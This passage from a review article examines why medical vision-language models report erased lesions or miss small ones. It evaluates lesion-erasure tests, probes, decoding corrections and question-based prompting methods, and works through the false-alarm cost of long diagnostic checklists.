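A more informative test removes only the lesion from the image. Gurram and colleagues used software to paint plausible tissue over the lesions in 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. A model that relies on the lesion should change its answer when the lesion is painted over, but not after the control edit. The table gives results for one model from each of the three companies.

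| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Reports the lesion after its erasure | Reports a finding on unedited lesion-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

The nine models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. The question alone can't explain this, because the same questions produced no such reports on grey images. The surrounding tissue, traces of the lesion or the edit itself must have contributed.

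Some erasures were imperfect. Two specialists, who weren't told which images had been edited, judged 36 edited images and still found the lesion on 16. On the other 20, the nine models reported the lesion 43.3% of the time, so leftover traces don't account for most of the effect. Cautionary prompts, worked examples, higher image resolution and the highest reasoning setting didn't solve the problem. Under every condition, the three models in the table reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions in a subset of 150 cases.

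Narrower questions may have reduced these errors. The models reported 26.9% of erased polyps when asked about polyps, compared with 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. But the two questions were asked about different images, with only 24 for the polyp question, and a "yes" to the broader question would be correct if the image showed another abnormality.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested open models by swapping in another patient's X-ray. When only one of the two X-rays showed the finding, a model that answered correctly for the first should have given the opposite answer for the second. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, so its answer never changed. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers.

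The researchers also blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma 4's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's. Covering an area of the same size at a matching position elsewhere changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%, respectively. The marked region mattered, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. Some may have stayed the same because another marked region was still visible, since the radiologist had marked more than one region in 176 of the 452 cases and the mask covered only one. DrVD-Bench includes a similar test with erased lesions.

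### What training rewards

A radiology report mostly records conclusions. A radiologist follows the edge of each lung to the chest wall, then writes only "No pneumothorax." A model trained to reproduce such reports gets the image and the conclusion, but not the observations in between.

The way training scores a model also favours the prior. The usual penalty for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For a finding present in 5% of images, a model that always assigns 50% to "present" and 50% to "absent" has an average penalty of 0.69. One that ignores the image and always assigns 95% to "absent" averages 0.20. Learning the base rate therefore removes 71% of the penalty without using the image. Three quarters of the remaining penalty comes from the 5% of images that show the finding.

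Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that the mirages they report have a similar explanation, in that ignoring the image can be the easiest way to predict the right next word. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds that a model may learn which question phrasings are almost always followed by "yes" in chest X-ray datasets.

Experiments with ordinary photographs show that training can make the problem worse. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on the *Mirage* results and distinguish three stages at which an error can begin: registering what visual input is available, recognising what it shows and drawing a conclusion from it. To test the first stage, they replaced all the visual tokens with empty placeholders and asked Qwen3-VL whether the image contained a named object. It wrongly answered yes 2.5% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning on 46,000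 examples, mostly questions and answers about images, that rose to 31.2%.

Zhao and colleagues then added a second fine-tuning task, in which the model had to identify where part of a photograph belonged in the full frame. After this training, the false "yes" rate without an image was only 0.8%. When the model received a real photograph of something else, the rate was 15.6% in the original model, 17.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.1% with the extra task. The model had become better at recognising that an image was missing, but little better at checking what an image showed.

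The best medical evidence that training data matter comes from Gurram and colleagues, who trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on images with lesions present and erased. The share of erased lesions it still reported fell from 42.0% to 9.6%, and its accuracy on images with lesions rose from 75.8% to 84.9%. But it did no better than the original model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient and with a polyp in only one frame. On similar pairs from a new hospital, a version also trained on unedited images beat two of the three commercial models in the table.

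These experiments change several things about the training data at once, so none isolates the effect of leaving out intermediate observations. This omission is a plausible explanation, but it has the least direct support of the four. A proper test would train the same model on the same images with and without the written observations.

### Small lesions and coarse visual tokens

Each visual token in MedGemma covers a square of the chest X-ray, and a round nodule 6 millimetres across fills about 4% of that square. Whether the token preserves the nodule depends on what the encoder has learned to extract. *Lost in the Hype* (2026), a study of why medical models do poorly at classifying images, argues that later parts of a model can't reconstruct what the encoder missed. It also identifies the projection layer as a place where fine detail can disappear.

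Models detect small lesions much less often than large ones. *ReVision3D* (2026) tested 13 frontier models on scans of 31 patients with liver lesions. No model found more than 7 of the 52 lesions smaller than 5 millilitres (a sphere of that volume is about 2 centimetres across). Ten of the 13 models found at least 55% of lesions larger than 100 millilitres, though there were only 11 of these. Small lesions may be harder to detect for other reasons, such as low contrast, so the size pattern alone doesn't show where the models lose the information.

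In *ReVision3D*, training the language side of a model improved detection of larger lesions but not the smallest ones. Reading the scan more densely raised detection of the smallest to between 29% and 37%, and adapting the part of the model that processes the image raised it to 69% (36 of 52). Most of the smallest lesions were therefore detectable in the scans, and the main obstacle was how the model processed the image.

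*Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) found a smaller effect in a system that flags unusual regions rather than answering questions. The system's coarse tokens averaged over a larger volume, which weakened the signal from small lesions. Finer tokens raised detection of brain metastases under 100 cubic millimetres from 6.9% to 17.2%.

Lesion size only partly explains the missed metastases. In *Can Its Own Misses Teach an MLLM to Find Small Brain Metastases?* (2026), Gemma 4 found fewer than half of the metastases in every size group when allowed one false alarm per scan. MedGemma found none at that setting.

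### Attention to the wrong words and regions

As a language model writes each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier text and visual tokens. The weights add up to one and control how much each token contributes to the next step of the calculation. In *CMID*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe an X-ray of an enlarged heart on which LLaVA-Med v1.5 gave 73% of its attention to text. Its attention to the image was scattered over the abdomen, and it answered "No obvious abnormality." After the researchers' correction, 56% of the attention went to the image and the model answered "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

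The correction's average effect is better evidence than a single case, and a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence on the answer. The correction compares the model's predictions when the most-attended part of the image is hidden with its predictions when everything else is hidden, then adjusts the answer. Accuracy on VQA-RAD's yes/no questions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Removing the part that counters reliance on text lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and removing the part that counters scattered visual attention lowered it by 1.8 points. Misplaced attention seems to explain some errors, but most remained after the correction.

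*Localizing Before Answering* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test of both problems. Its benchmark, HEAL-MedVQA, has 67,000 question-answer pairs about chest X-rays. The benchmark's two tests start with questions to which a model has correctly answered yes, such as whether the left lower lung shows pneumonia. The textual perturbation test changes the disease or body part in the question. The visual perturbation test keeps the question but replaces that region of the image with the same region from a patient without the diagnosis. In both tests the answer should change to no, and the score is the share of answers that do. The table shows results for X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one of the benchmark's two sources.

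| Model | Body part changed in the question | Disease changed in the question | Region replaced in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| CheXagent | 62.1% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| LLaVA-Med | 76.4% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| LobA (the researchers' method) | 79.2% | 80.1% | 73.4% |

Gemini 1.5 still reported the disease in 59% of cases after the relevant region had been replaced. The commercial models are old and, unlike the open models, were not trained on the benchmark. The test also lacked the kind of control edit Gurram and colleagues used, so the pasting itself may have caused some of the changed answers.

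Nguyen and colleagues also found that models attend to regions the question didn't ask about. In one example, LLaVA-Med gave the word "lung" more weight than any part of the image and focused on the wrong area. This evidence comes from example attention maps, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Their remedy, Localize-before-Answer (LobA), trains LLaVA-Med to name the relevant region before it answers. A segmentation model outlines the region, and the software increases the vision encoder's attention to it. LobA also gives extra weight in the final answer to words that became more probable after this change. It scored 2.8 to 3.9 points higher than LLaVA-Med alone on the three tests in the table, and 1.4 to 2.1 points higher on X-rays from the other source. Performance fell slightly when the outline was very poor, which happened in about 9% of cases.

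Locating the region first seems to have contributed little by itself. Nguyen and colleagues found that training the model to do this changed its scores on six measures of robustness and accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 points. The full method, which also adjusts the model's attention, improved all six scores by 1.6 to 3.4 points.

### Correct answers inside the model

A model sometimes contains the information needed for a correct answer even though its written answer is wrong. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, looked for this information with a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Each layer of the model produces a vector *h* for the last token of the input. The probe scores each answer option by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, using learned weights, and adding a constant. It then predicts the option with the highest score. The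 researchers trained one probe per layer on up to 1,000 labelled examples, chose the best layer on separate data and left the model unchanged.

On average over PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the correct answer 57.1% of the time, while a probe on the same model got 79.5% right. In one example, a model described a bluish, lobed mass in a pathology image and wrongly answered yes, while the probe correctly predicted no.

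That comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples. For two models, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained probes after replacing every image with a black one.

| Model and test | Written answer, real image | Probe, real image | Probe, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% |
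| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% |

On VQA-RAD, a probe given no useful image was about as accurate as the model's written answers with the real image. Much of the probe's accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the questions and answers. The real image raised the probe's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, which shows that the model had encoded some visual information.

The comparison is fairer when the model gets at least as much training as the probe. After models were fine-tuned on each dataset's full training set, their written answers averaged 79.5% on SLAKE and 59.5% on VQA-RAD, while probes on the same fine-tuned models averaged 84.7% and 70.3%. On PathVQA, where the original gap was largest, the written answers caught up with the probes. Unfamiliarity with the task therefore explains only part of the gap.

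A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the answer from the activations, but not that the model uses that information when it writes or that a better question would bring it out. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model may store it in a form that a linear formula can't extract. The method also helped most with fairly coarse questions, such as which organ is present or what type of scan it is, so the results may not apply to faint lesions. Kale and Bajwa's classifier for pneumothorax, which worked on two models that always answered no, is closer to the clinical problem.

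### Measuring each word's dependence on the image

Other methods estimate how much an answer depends on the image while the model is writing it. Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, run the model on the original image and on a copy with added noise. For each possible next token, they calculate

score = (P_original − P_noisy) / (P_original + P_noisy)

The score is positive if adding noise to the image makes the token less probable, which suggests that the token depends on the image. It is negative if noise makes the token more probable. Suppose a model is locating an abnormality. With the original image, it gives "left" a probability of 0.50 and "right" 0.40. With the noisy image, these become 0.60 and 0.20, so the score is −0.09 for "left" and +0.33 for "right". The method multiplies each original probability by one plus its score. This gives 0.45 for "left" and 0.53 for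 "right", so the model now writes "right".

This raised MedGemma's overall score on VQA-RAD from 56.3% to 64.5% and LLaVA-Med's from 53.6% to 57.8%, but raised CheXagent's by less than one point. An older method that makes a similar comparison with a fixed weight lowered all three models' scores. A high score for a word shows only that the word depends on the image, so a word based on a misread shadow can also score high.

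In *VIHD* (2026), Chen, Ma and colleagues use a related test to detect errors. They hide the 10% of visual tokens that get the most attention and compare the model's sampled answers before and after. With one model on VQA-RAD, their measure ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a sound one 78% of the time. A measure based only on how much repeated answers vary in meaning did so 49% of the time, about the same as chance, likely because an answer driven by the prior comes out the same way every time.

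### Which causes more questions could address

Extra questions are most likely to help when the visual tokens contain the relevant detail but the model doesn't use it to answer a broad question. Asking about the edge of the lung, for example, may give the model a stronger cue. The probe results suggest that models have some visual information they don't use. But the narrower question also has a language prior. If "yes" usually followed that phrasing in training, the model may output "yes" without using the image.

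When a model's training has gaps, questions can supply the missing order of steps but not the skill each step requires. A model that never learned to recognise the edge of a collapsed lung may answer a question about that edge no better than it answered the original question. It is also unclear whether questions would correct misplaced attention. Naming a region could direct the model to it, but in LobA most of the benefit came from changing how the encoder processed the image.

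Questions alone can't recover detail that the encoder never captured. *Lost in the Hype* points out that when the image comes before the question, the language model processes the visual tokens without any influence from the question. A new question can draw different information from them but can't change them. Independent, joint and multi-turn questioning all use the same visual tokens, V. If F is the finding, I(·;·) is the amount of information one thing carries about another, and the questions are fixed in advance, then

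I(F; a₁, …, a₅) ≤ I(F; V)

The model's answers, however many it gives, can't together contain more information about the finding than the visual tokens do. To get past this limit, the system needs new visual input, such as an enlarged crop or slices it had skipped. Even that may not be enough, since the models in Gurram and colleagues' main test could enlarge regions and adjust the contrast but still reported at least 41% of the erased lesions.

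The inequality no longer holds if the person writing the questions has seen the image. A radiologist who asks about the edge of the right lung because there is a thin line there gives the model information it didn't get from the visual tokens. The model may then answer correctly because of that hint, which a user who doesn't know what the image shows couldn't have provided.

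## Methods that add questions without retraining the model

One way to test whether extra questions help a model get more information from an image is to change only the questions and leave the model as it is. Researchers have published several methods of this kind since 2023, usually reporting large gains. Many of these methods also add a second, stronger model or allow several attempts at the answer, so it is often hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the questions. Most of the papers also report a single accuracy figure, which can hide cases where a method misses fewer findings but invents more.

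### Socratic questioning

The idea started with text. In *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer a question and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is high, the process stops. Otherwise, the model writes simpler sub-questions and handles each the same way, breaking it down further if necessary. It rewrites each answer as a statement, called a hint, and uses the hints to try the original question again. Preset limits on depth and the number of rounds ensure that the process ends.

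On four sets of maths, science and logic questions, the method averaged 50.7%, compared with 46.0% for the best version of chain of thought. For photographs, the researchers added a vision model, BLIP-2, to describe the part of the image relevant to each sub-question. When ChatGPT graded the answers by meaning, the method beat BLIP-2 alone by about six points on two tests that require outside knowledge. On a third test, which mostly involves recognising what a photograph shows, it scored 54.4%, lower than the 57.2% for BLIP-2 alone. When grading required exact wording, the method beat BLIP-2 alone on all three tests. The recognition test is the most relevant to medical images, because missing a small pneumothorax is mainly a failure of recognition.

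Qi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was overconfident and so seldom asked sub-questions. This is a problem for any method that stops when the model is confident, since it asks no further questions once the model confidently labels an X-ray normal.

*Socratic Questioning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with nearly the same name, reports a 31.2% improvement in a hallucination score, but most of that improvement came from retraining the model. The researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5, partly on questions and answers that GPT-4V had written about photographs of everyday activities. GPT-4 then graded the model's descriptions of 100 similar photographs, and the score rose from 69.3 to 90.9. Having the model ask and answer its own questions before each description added only 2.1 points.

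Hu and colleagues also used POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. On the test's hardest setting, the retrained model correctly reported 82.8% of the objects that were present, up from 79.1%. But the published figures imply that it also reported about 12% of absent objects as present, up from 9%, so overall accuracy hardly changed. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes most of its gain on general photographs to training. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 46.8% to 51.6%, and training the model to pose sub-questions raised it to 52.2%.

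### Follow-up questions from a second model

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) applied progressive questioning to medical images in *AMANDA*. Their motivating example is the question "Does the chest X-ray look healthy?" They write that models typically reply with something like "no obvious abnormalities" without examining the features that matter. Their system pairs a medical vision-language model, usually LLaVA-Med v1.5, which receives the image, with GPT-4o, which works only with text.

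LLaVA-Med first writes a caption and an initial answer. GPT-4o uses these to write a revised answer and then scores its confidence in that answer out of 5. If the score is above 3, the process ends. Otherwise, GPT-4o writes three follow-up questions for LLaVA-Med:

| Level | Example of a follow-up question |
|---|---|
| General observation | What is the overall appearance of the image? |
| Anatomy | What is the appearance and position of the cardiac silhouette? |
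| Detailed findings | Are there any infiltrates or masses in the lower right lung field? |

GPT-4o also looks up related facts in SPOKE, a large database of biomedical knowledge. The questions, answers and facts go into a running history, which GPT-4o uses to revise its answer and write any further questions. The system stops after three rounds even if its confidence is still low.

AMANDA raised LLaVA-Med's average score on seven benchmarks from 42.1% to 61.5%. The baseline was LLaVA-Med answering once without GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of a much stronger language model. A simpler method, in which a language model answers from captions alone, averaged 55.1%. IdealGPT, an earlier system that breaks questions down without a medical ordering, reached 60.2%. Asking about general appearance, then anatomy, then details therefore added little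 over generic questioning with LLaVA-Med, though AMANDA led IdealGPT by 2.5 and 5.4 points with two other medical models.

Removing only the follow-up questions gives a better estimate of what they contribute. Wang and colleagues did this on two benchmarks.

| Test | LLaVA-Med alone | Full system | Full system without follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, open questions | 30.5% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
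| VQA-RAD, closed questions | 52.9% | 61.0% | 56.6% |
| SLAKE, open questions | 41.7% | 54.4% | 50.3% |
| SLAKE, closed questions | 45.0% | 70.4% | 64.7% |

The full system scored an average of 14.5 points higher than LLaVA-Med, and 10.1 points higher without the follow-up questions. The questions therefore added about 4.4 points, a useful improvement that accounts for 30% of the gain.

The choice of language model also mattered. The gain on SLAKE's open questions shrank from 8.3 points to 1.1 when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a smaller open model and used a different medical model, Med-InstructBLIP. On SLAKE's closed questions, the smaller model did slightly better than GPT-4o.

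The scoring may exaggerate the improvement. On open questions, the score is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply, which favours longer replies. On closed questions, the software looks for the first "yes" or "no" in the reply. LLaVA-Med alone scored 34.5% on one set of yes/no questions and 22.8% on another, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of its replies may have contained no clear yes or no, and GPT-4o could fix that without adding any information about the image.

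Wang and colleagues also tested for hallucination with 1,500 questions from ProbMed, which asks about both real and absent findings. LLaVA-Med's average accuracy rose from 30.6% to 77.9%. The gains were largest on questions about organs and conditions. On questions about abnormalities, LLaVA-Med improved from 22.0% to 54.0%, but Med-InstructBLIP improved only from 60.6% to 64.4%, and a third model, Med-BLIVA, fell from 61.8% to 61.2%. Wang and colleagues don't report separate rates for missed and fabricated findings, although ProbMed's yes/no questions would have allowed them to.

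More questioning sometimes lowered accuracy. On VQA-RAD's closed questions, Med-InstructBLIP scored 66.5% with three rounds every time and 68.8% when questioning stopped once GPT-4o was confident. The second approach averaged 0.61 rounds, so at least 39% of the questions had no follow-up. Wang and colleagues explain that extra rounds can add noise and overturn correct answers. *UCAgents* (2025) raises a related concern about systems in which several models debate an image. It argues that open discussion rewards persuasion over visual evidence, and gives each model a fixed role instead.

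The baseline didn't get equal computation. A fairer one would give GPT-4o several LLaVA-Med captions, using as much total computation as the follow-up questions. It would also help to know how GPT-4o performed when given the image itself. Some newer systems also inspect images more closely in repeated steps, but they train the model to do so. *MIRA* (2026) trains a model to seek further evidence and correct itself, and *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) uses a training template in which the model inspects the whole image, then an outlined target, before giving a diagnosis.

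### Describing the image before naming a disease

AMANDA's later questions name possible abnormalities. In *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoided naming any abnormality or disease in their first step. They asked Llama 3.2 Vision, a general model with 11 billion parameters, to "Describe visual features detected in the image". A language model then read the description, but not the image, and chose between two labels, such as normal and pneumonia.

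The researchers repeated this 16 times per image, sampling a new description each time. They used the share of runs that chose the disease label as that label's probability. The number of runs was fixed, and no run used information from another. Combining many samples this way is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation to produce each answer rather than to train the model.

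The two baselines, one asking for the label directly and the other using chain of thought, also got 16 samples each, which makes this comparison fairer than most. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half.

| Test | Samples | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Describe, then diagnose |
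|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue slides | 1 | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.544 |
| Colon tissue slides | 16 | 0.562 | 0.529 | 0.653 |
| Retinal photographs | 1 | 0.607 | 0.580 | 0.570 |
| Retinal photographs | 16 | 0.707 | 0.672 | 0.705 |

With one sample, describing the image first was slightly worse than asking directly, so separating the two steps didn't help by itself. With 16 samples, describing first was clearly better on the tissue slides and equally good on the retinal photographs. Byun and colleagues suggest that a single neutral description often misses the features relevant to the disease, and that several together are more likely to include them.

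Describe-then-diagnose needs two model calls per sample, while a direct answer needs one, although the second call can use a small model, since a language model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 11 billion. Repeated sampling can also raise AUC just by making the scale finer. A single yes/no answer allows only two scores, which makes AUC the mean of sensitivity and specificity, while sixteen answers allow 17 scores. This applies to all three methods, but it means that the gain from repeated sampling isn't all due to better perception.

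The researchers also tried telling the model to describe only features associated with the disease in question. This lowered the AUC, and they think the instruction led the model to hallucinate and overdiagnose. A neutral first question may therefore be safer than a targeted one, although it needs more samples. The paper doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, so it doesn't show whether the neutral question reduced fabricated findings.

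### Explaining the disease in the question

*Prompting Medical Large Vision-Language Models to Diagnose Pathologies by Visual Question Answering* (Guo and Terzopoulos, 2025) provides the figures that the other papers lack. It tests two ways to improve LLaVA-Med's answers to questions such as "Does this image have Edema?" Both methods add information that a careful questioner might include, but neither adds sub-questions.

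The first method puts an explanation of the disease before the question. For fluid around the lungs, the explanation lists signs such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The second method keeps the explanation and adds the prediction of a small image classifier, trained separately for each disease. If the classifier finds no disease, the prompt includes a statement that "another agent" puts the probability of disease at, for example, 10%. The researchers set this number by hand, and they leave the classifier's prediction out of the prompt when it finds disease. In both methods, LLaVA-Med answers only once.

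The table shows sensitivity and specificity for three conditions on 668 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, calculated from the paper's published counts and rates. Atelectasis is the collapse of part or all of a lung.

| Condition | Measure | Plain question | With explanation | With explanation and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Sensitivity | 44.4% | 91.6% | 83.1% |
| | Specificity | 63.3% | 7.6% | 25.5% |
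| Enlarged heart | Sensitivity | 20.0% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| | Specificity | 80.9% | 12.8% | 54.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs | Sensitivity | 49.2% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| | Specificity | 62.5% | 9.7% | 44.5% |

The explanation made LLaVA-Med answer yes to nearly every question. It reported atelectasis in 163 of the 178 X-rays that showed it and in 453 of the 490 that didn't. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 50% for all three conditions, which is no better than chance and slightly lower than with the plain question.

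The paper nevertheless counts the explanation as an improvement for atelectasis and an enlarged heart, because it raised the F1 score. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive answers that are correct). It doesn't count images that the model correctly identifies as normal, so a model can raise its F1 by answering yes more often. For atelectasis, F1 rose from 36.5% with the plain question to 41.0% with the explanation, but always answering yes would have scored 42.1%.

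Adding the classifier raised balanced accuracy to about 67% for an enlarged heart and 65% for fluid around the lungs. But the classifier had been trained on thousands of labelled X-rays, an advantage LLaVA-Med lacked when given only the plain question. On its own, the classifier had F1 scores of 59.2% for atelectasis and 52.7% for fluid, compared with 42.8% and 38.8% for LLaVA-Med with the classifier's output. The combination was slightly better only for an enlarged heart, at 51.5% against 50.6%. A hospital with such a classifier might do better to use it directly.

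For pneumothorax, the explanation again raised LLaVA-Med's sensitivity, from 16.7% to 78.5% on 5,159 X-rays from another dataset, MIMIC-CXR. But only 2.6% of its positive answers were correct, no better than picking X-rays at random, since 2.8% of all the X-rays showed a pneumothorax.

Kale and Bajwa saw the same trade-off when they changed only the format of the request. Requiring a one-word answer raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's sensitivity to 79.2% for lung nodules and 69.4% for fluid, but raised false alarms by about as much. With the same prompt, its sensitivity for pneumothorax was only 6.2%. Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax under all four prompts tested, including one that told it to act as a radiologist. Changing the prompt can make a model answer yes more or less often without making it better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

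### Choosing a safer wording

If wording can push a model towards one answer, software could look for a wording that makes it depend more on the image. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask4VG*, try to do this before the model gives its final answer. A prompt produces several rewrites of the user's question. For each version, the method compares the model's answers to four images: the original, a slightly altered copy, a blank image and an image from another case. It calculates a risk score of the form

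risk = α(1 − S_vis) + βS_prior + γS_mis

S_vis measures how much the answer changes when the image is altered. S_prior and S_mis measure how similar the original answer is to the answers for the blank image and the other patient's image. α, β and γ weight these three terms, and a fourth term can penalise disagreement with the correct answer where one is available. A high score suggests that the model is following its language prior. The researchers train a small separate model to predict this score, choose the version of the question with the lowest predicted score, and give it to the unchanged vision-language model. The process ends with that model's answer, and the final prompt includes no earlier answers.

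When Qwen2-VL rewrote 1,793 VQA-RAD questions to be more visually specific, without any check on the risk of each rewrite, the average risk rose from 0.656 to 0.697 and accuracy fell from 34.8% to 31.7%. It would be hard for a user to guess which rewrites help. Changing "are the lungs normal appearing?" to "Are the lungs on this chest X-ray normal?" raised the risk, while changing "is the mass hyperdense?" to "Is the mass hyperdense on the CT image?" lowered it.

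The full method lowered the risk on the test questions from 0.658 to 0.623 and raised accuracy from 33.7% to 35.6%, a gain of about five correct answers out of about 270 questions. It also gained five on 300 questions from PMC-VQA. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Choosing questions by measured rather than predicted risk lowered the risk further, to 0.606, but accuracy on VQA-RAD was 35.2%, so lower risk didn't reliably mean more correct answers.

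One reason may be that the risk score can penalise a correct answer. If the model says the lungs are normal and the other patient's lungs are also normal, the answer should stay the same, but the score counts this as a sign of guessing. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as a weak stand-in for visual grounding and call the work a pilot. They report only accuracy and risk, so it's unclear whether the extra correct answers came from inventing fewer findings or missing fewer. The baseline answered each question once and didn't have the answers to altered images that the risk predictor uses.

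### Checking an answer with another question

*V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) adds a question after the model has answered. It turns the reply into a new question whose answer should match a detail in the original question. Suppose a user asks where in the lung a pneumothorax is, and the model replies "Left upper lung." A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, then writes a question such as "What abnormality is located in the left upper lung?" The vision-language model answers it using the same image, and DeepSeek compares the result with "pneumothorax". If they don't match, V-Loop flags the original answer as a probable hallucination. V-Loop makes only one check and doesn't correct the answer.

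While the model answers the second question, the software adds a share of the model's attention pattern from the first answer, so that the model relies on the same part of the image. This is meant to keep other parts of the image from affecting whether the model passes the check. Removing either this step or the specially written question made V-Loop worse at detecting errors.

Some questions, such as "What type of scan is this?", can't be reversed in this way. For these, V-Loop rephrases the original question and checks whether the answer stays the same. Yes/no questions often need this weaker check, and they made up 251 of the 451 VQA-RAD test questions. The table shows AUC, which here is the chance that a hallucinated answer gets a higher suspicion score than a sound one. It compares V-Loop with the best of six methods that use the model's word probabilities or the variation among its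 answers.

| Model | Open questions, V-Loop | Open questions, best other method | All questions, V-Loop | All questions, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 66.3% | 63.5% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Lingshu | 70.0% | 52.4% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| InternVL3 | 68.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% | 64.0% |

V-Loop was better on open questions for all three models, by a wide margin for Lingshu. Across all questions, it was best only for MedGemma, and for Lingshu it was no better than chance.

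Jin and colleagues tried to match the computation each method used by allowing the sampling methods only two extra answers per question. V-Loop needs one extra answer from the vision-language model, plus processing by DeepSeek. Two samples give little information about how much an answer varies, and the radiology study of semantic entropy described earlier used 15. Jin and colleagues left VASE, a method that needs more computation, out of their main comparison. On open questions from another dataset, VQA-Med-2019, VASE scored 70.9% with MedGemma, against 66.0% for V-Loop, although V-Loop scored higher with the other two models. Combining VASE and V-Loop gave the best results, between 73.5% and 78.1%, so V-Loop's second question seems to provide information that repeated sampling doesn't.

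V-Loop seems better suited to catching some fabricated findings than missed ones. If the model gives a false location for a real abnormality, the reversed question may expose the mistake. An answer of "no abnormality" contains much less detail to check. Even a fabricated finding can pass if the model misreads the same shadow both times, and directing its attention to the same region could make this more likely. The paper has no separate results for the two kinds of error. Its labels came from an automatic grader that marked any answer containing an error as hallucinated.

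These checks also take time, and *MedICL* (2026) is unusual in reporting how much. Its method shows the model worked examples selected to match the scan type and body part, then asks again when a check suggests an answer is unreliable, which happened on about 40% of questions. Overall, the method took 1.8 times as long as a direct answer and needed 5.3 times as many passes through the model.

### The cost of a long checklist

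The simplest way to make sure a model checks for every finding is to ask about each one. Lotfinia and colleagues used a set of chest X-ray questions that could serve as a checklist, although they didn't use it as one. Thirteen of the questions are about findings such as a rib fracture, pneumonia or pneumothorax, and one is about "any acute abnormality".

With 95% specificity per question and independent errors, five questions give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm on a normal X-ray. For all 14, the chance is

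1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

To keep the overall rate at 5%, each question would need a specificity of about 99.6%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single odd shadow could trigger a yes to pneumonia, lung opacity and consolidation. The overall rate would stay at 5% if the same 5% of normal X-rays caused every false alarm, and would reach 70% if no normal X-ray caused more than one.

The next table compares this checklist with one broad question for 1,000 hypothetical patients, of whom 100 have a single abnormality each and 900 are healthy. The broad question has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. In this example, errors are independent, and asking about each finding raises the sensitivity to 80%.

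| | One broad question | 14 separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings reported (of 100) | 60 | 80 |
| Healthy patients with at least one false alarm (of 900) | 45 | 461 |

The checklist finds 20 more abnormalities but falsely flags 416 more healthy people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily someone can rule out the false alarms.

Real models can be much worse than this. In Guo and Terzopoulos's test, when LLaVA-Med was given the explanation and the classifier's opinion, its specificities for the three conditions were 25.5%, 54.2% and 44.5%. If those rates held for normal X-rays and the errors were independent, asking about all three conditions would produce at least one false alarm on 94% of them.

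A second check on each positive answer could reduce the problem. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) describes a checklist of 12 findings in which the model should mark a finding as present only if it can name a visible sign of it. The model fills in the checklist before seeing the report sentence it will later check, so the sentence can't influence its answers. That model had extra training, but a user could add the same rule to an ordinary prompt.

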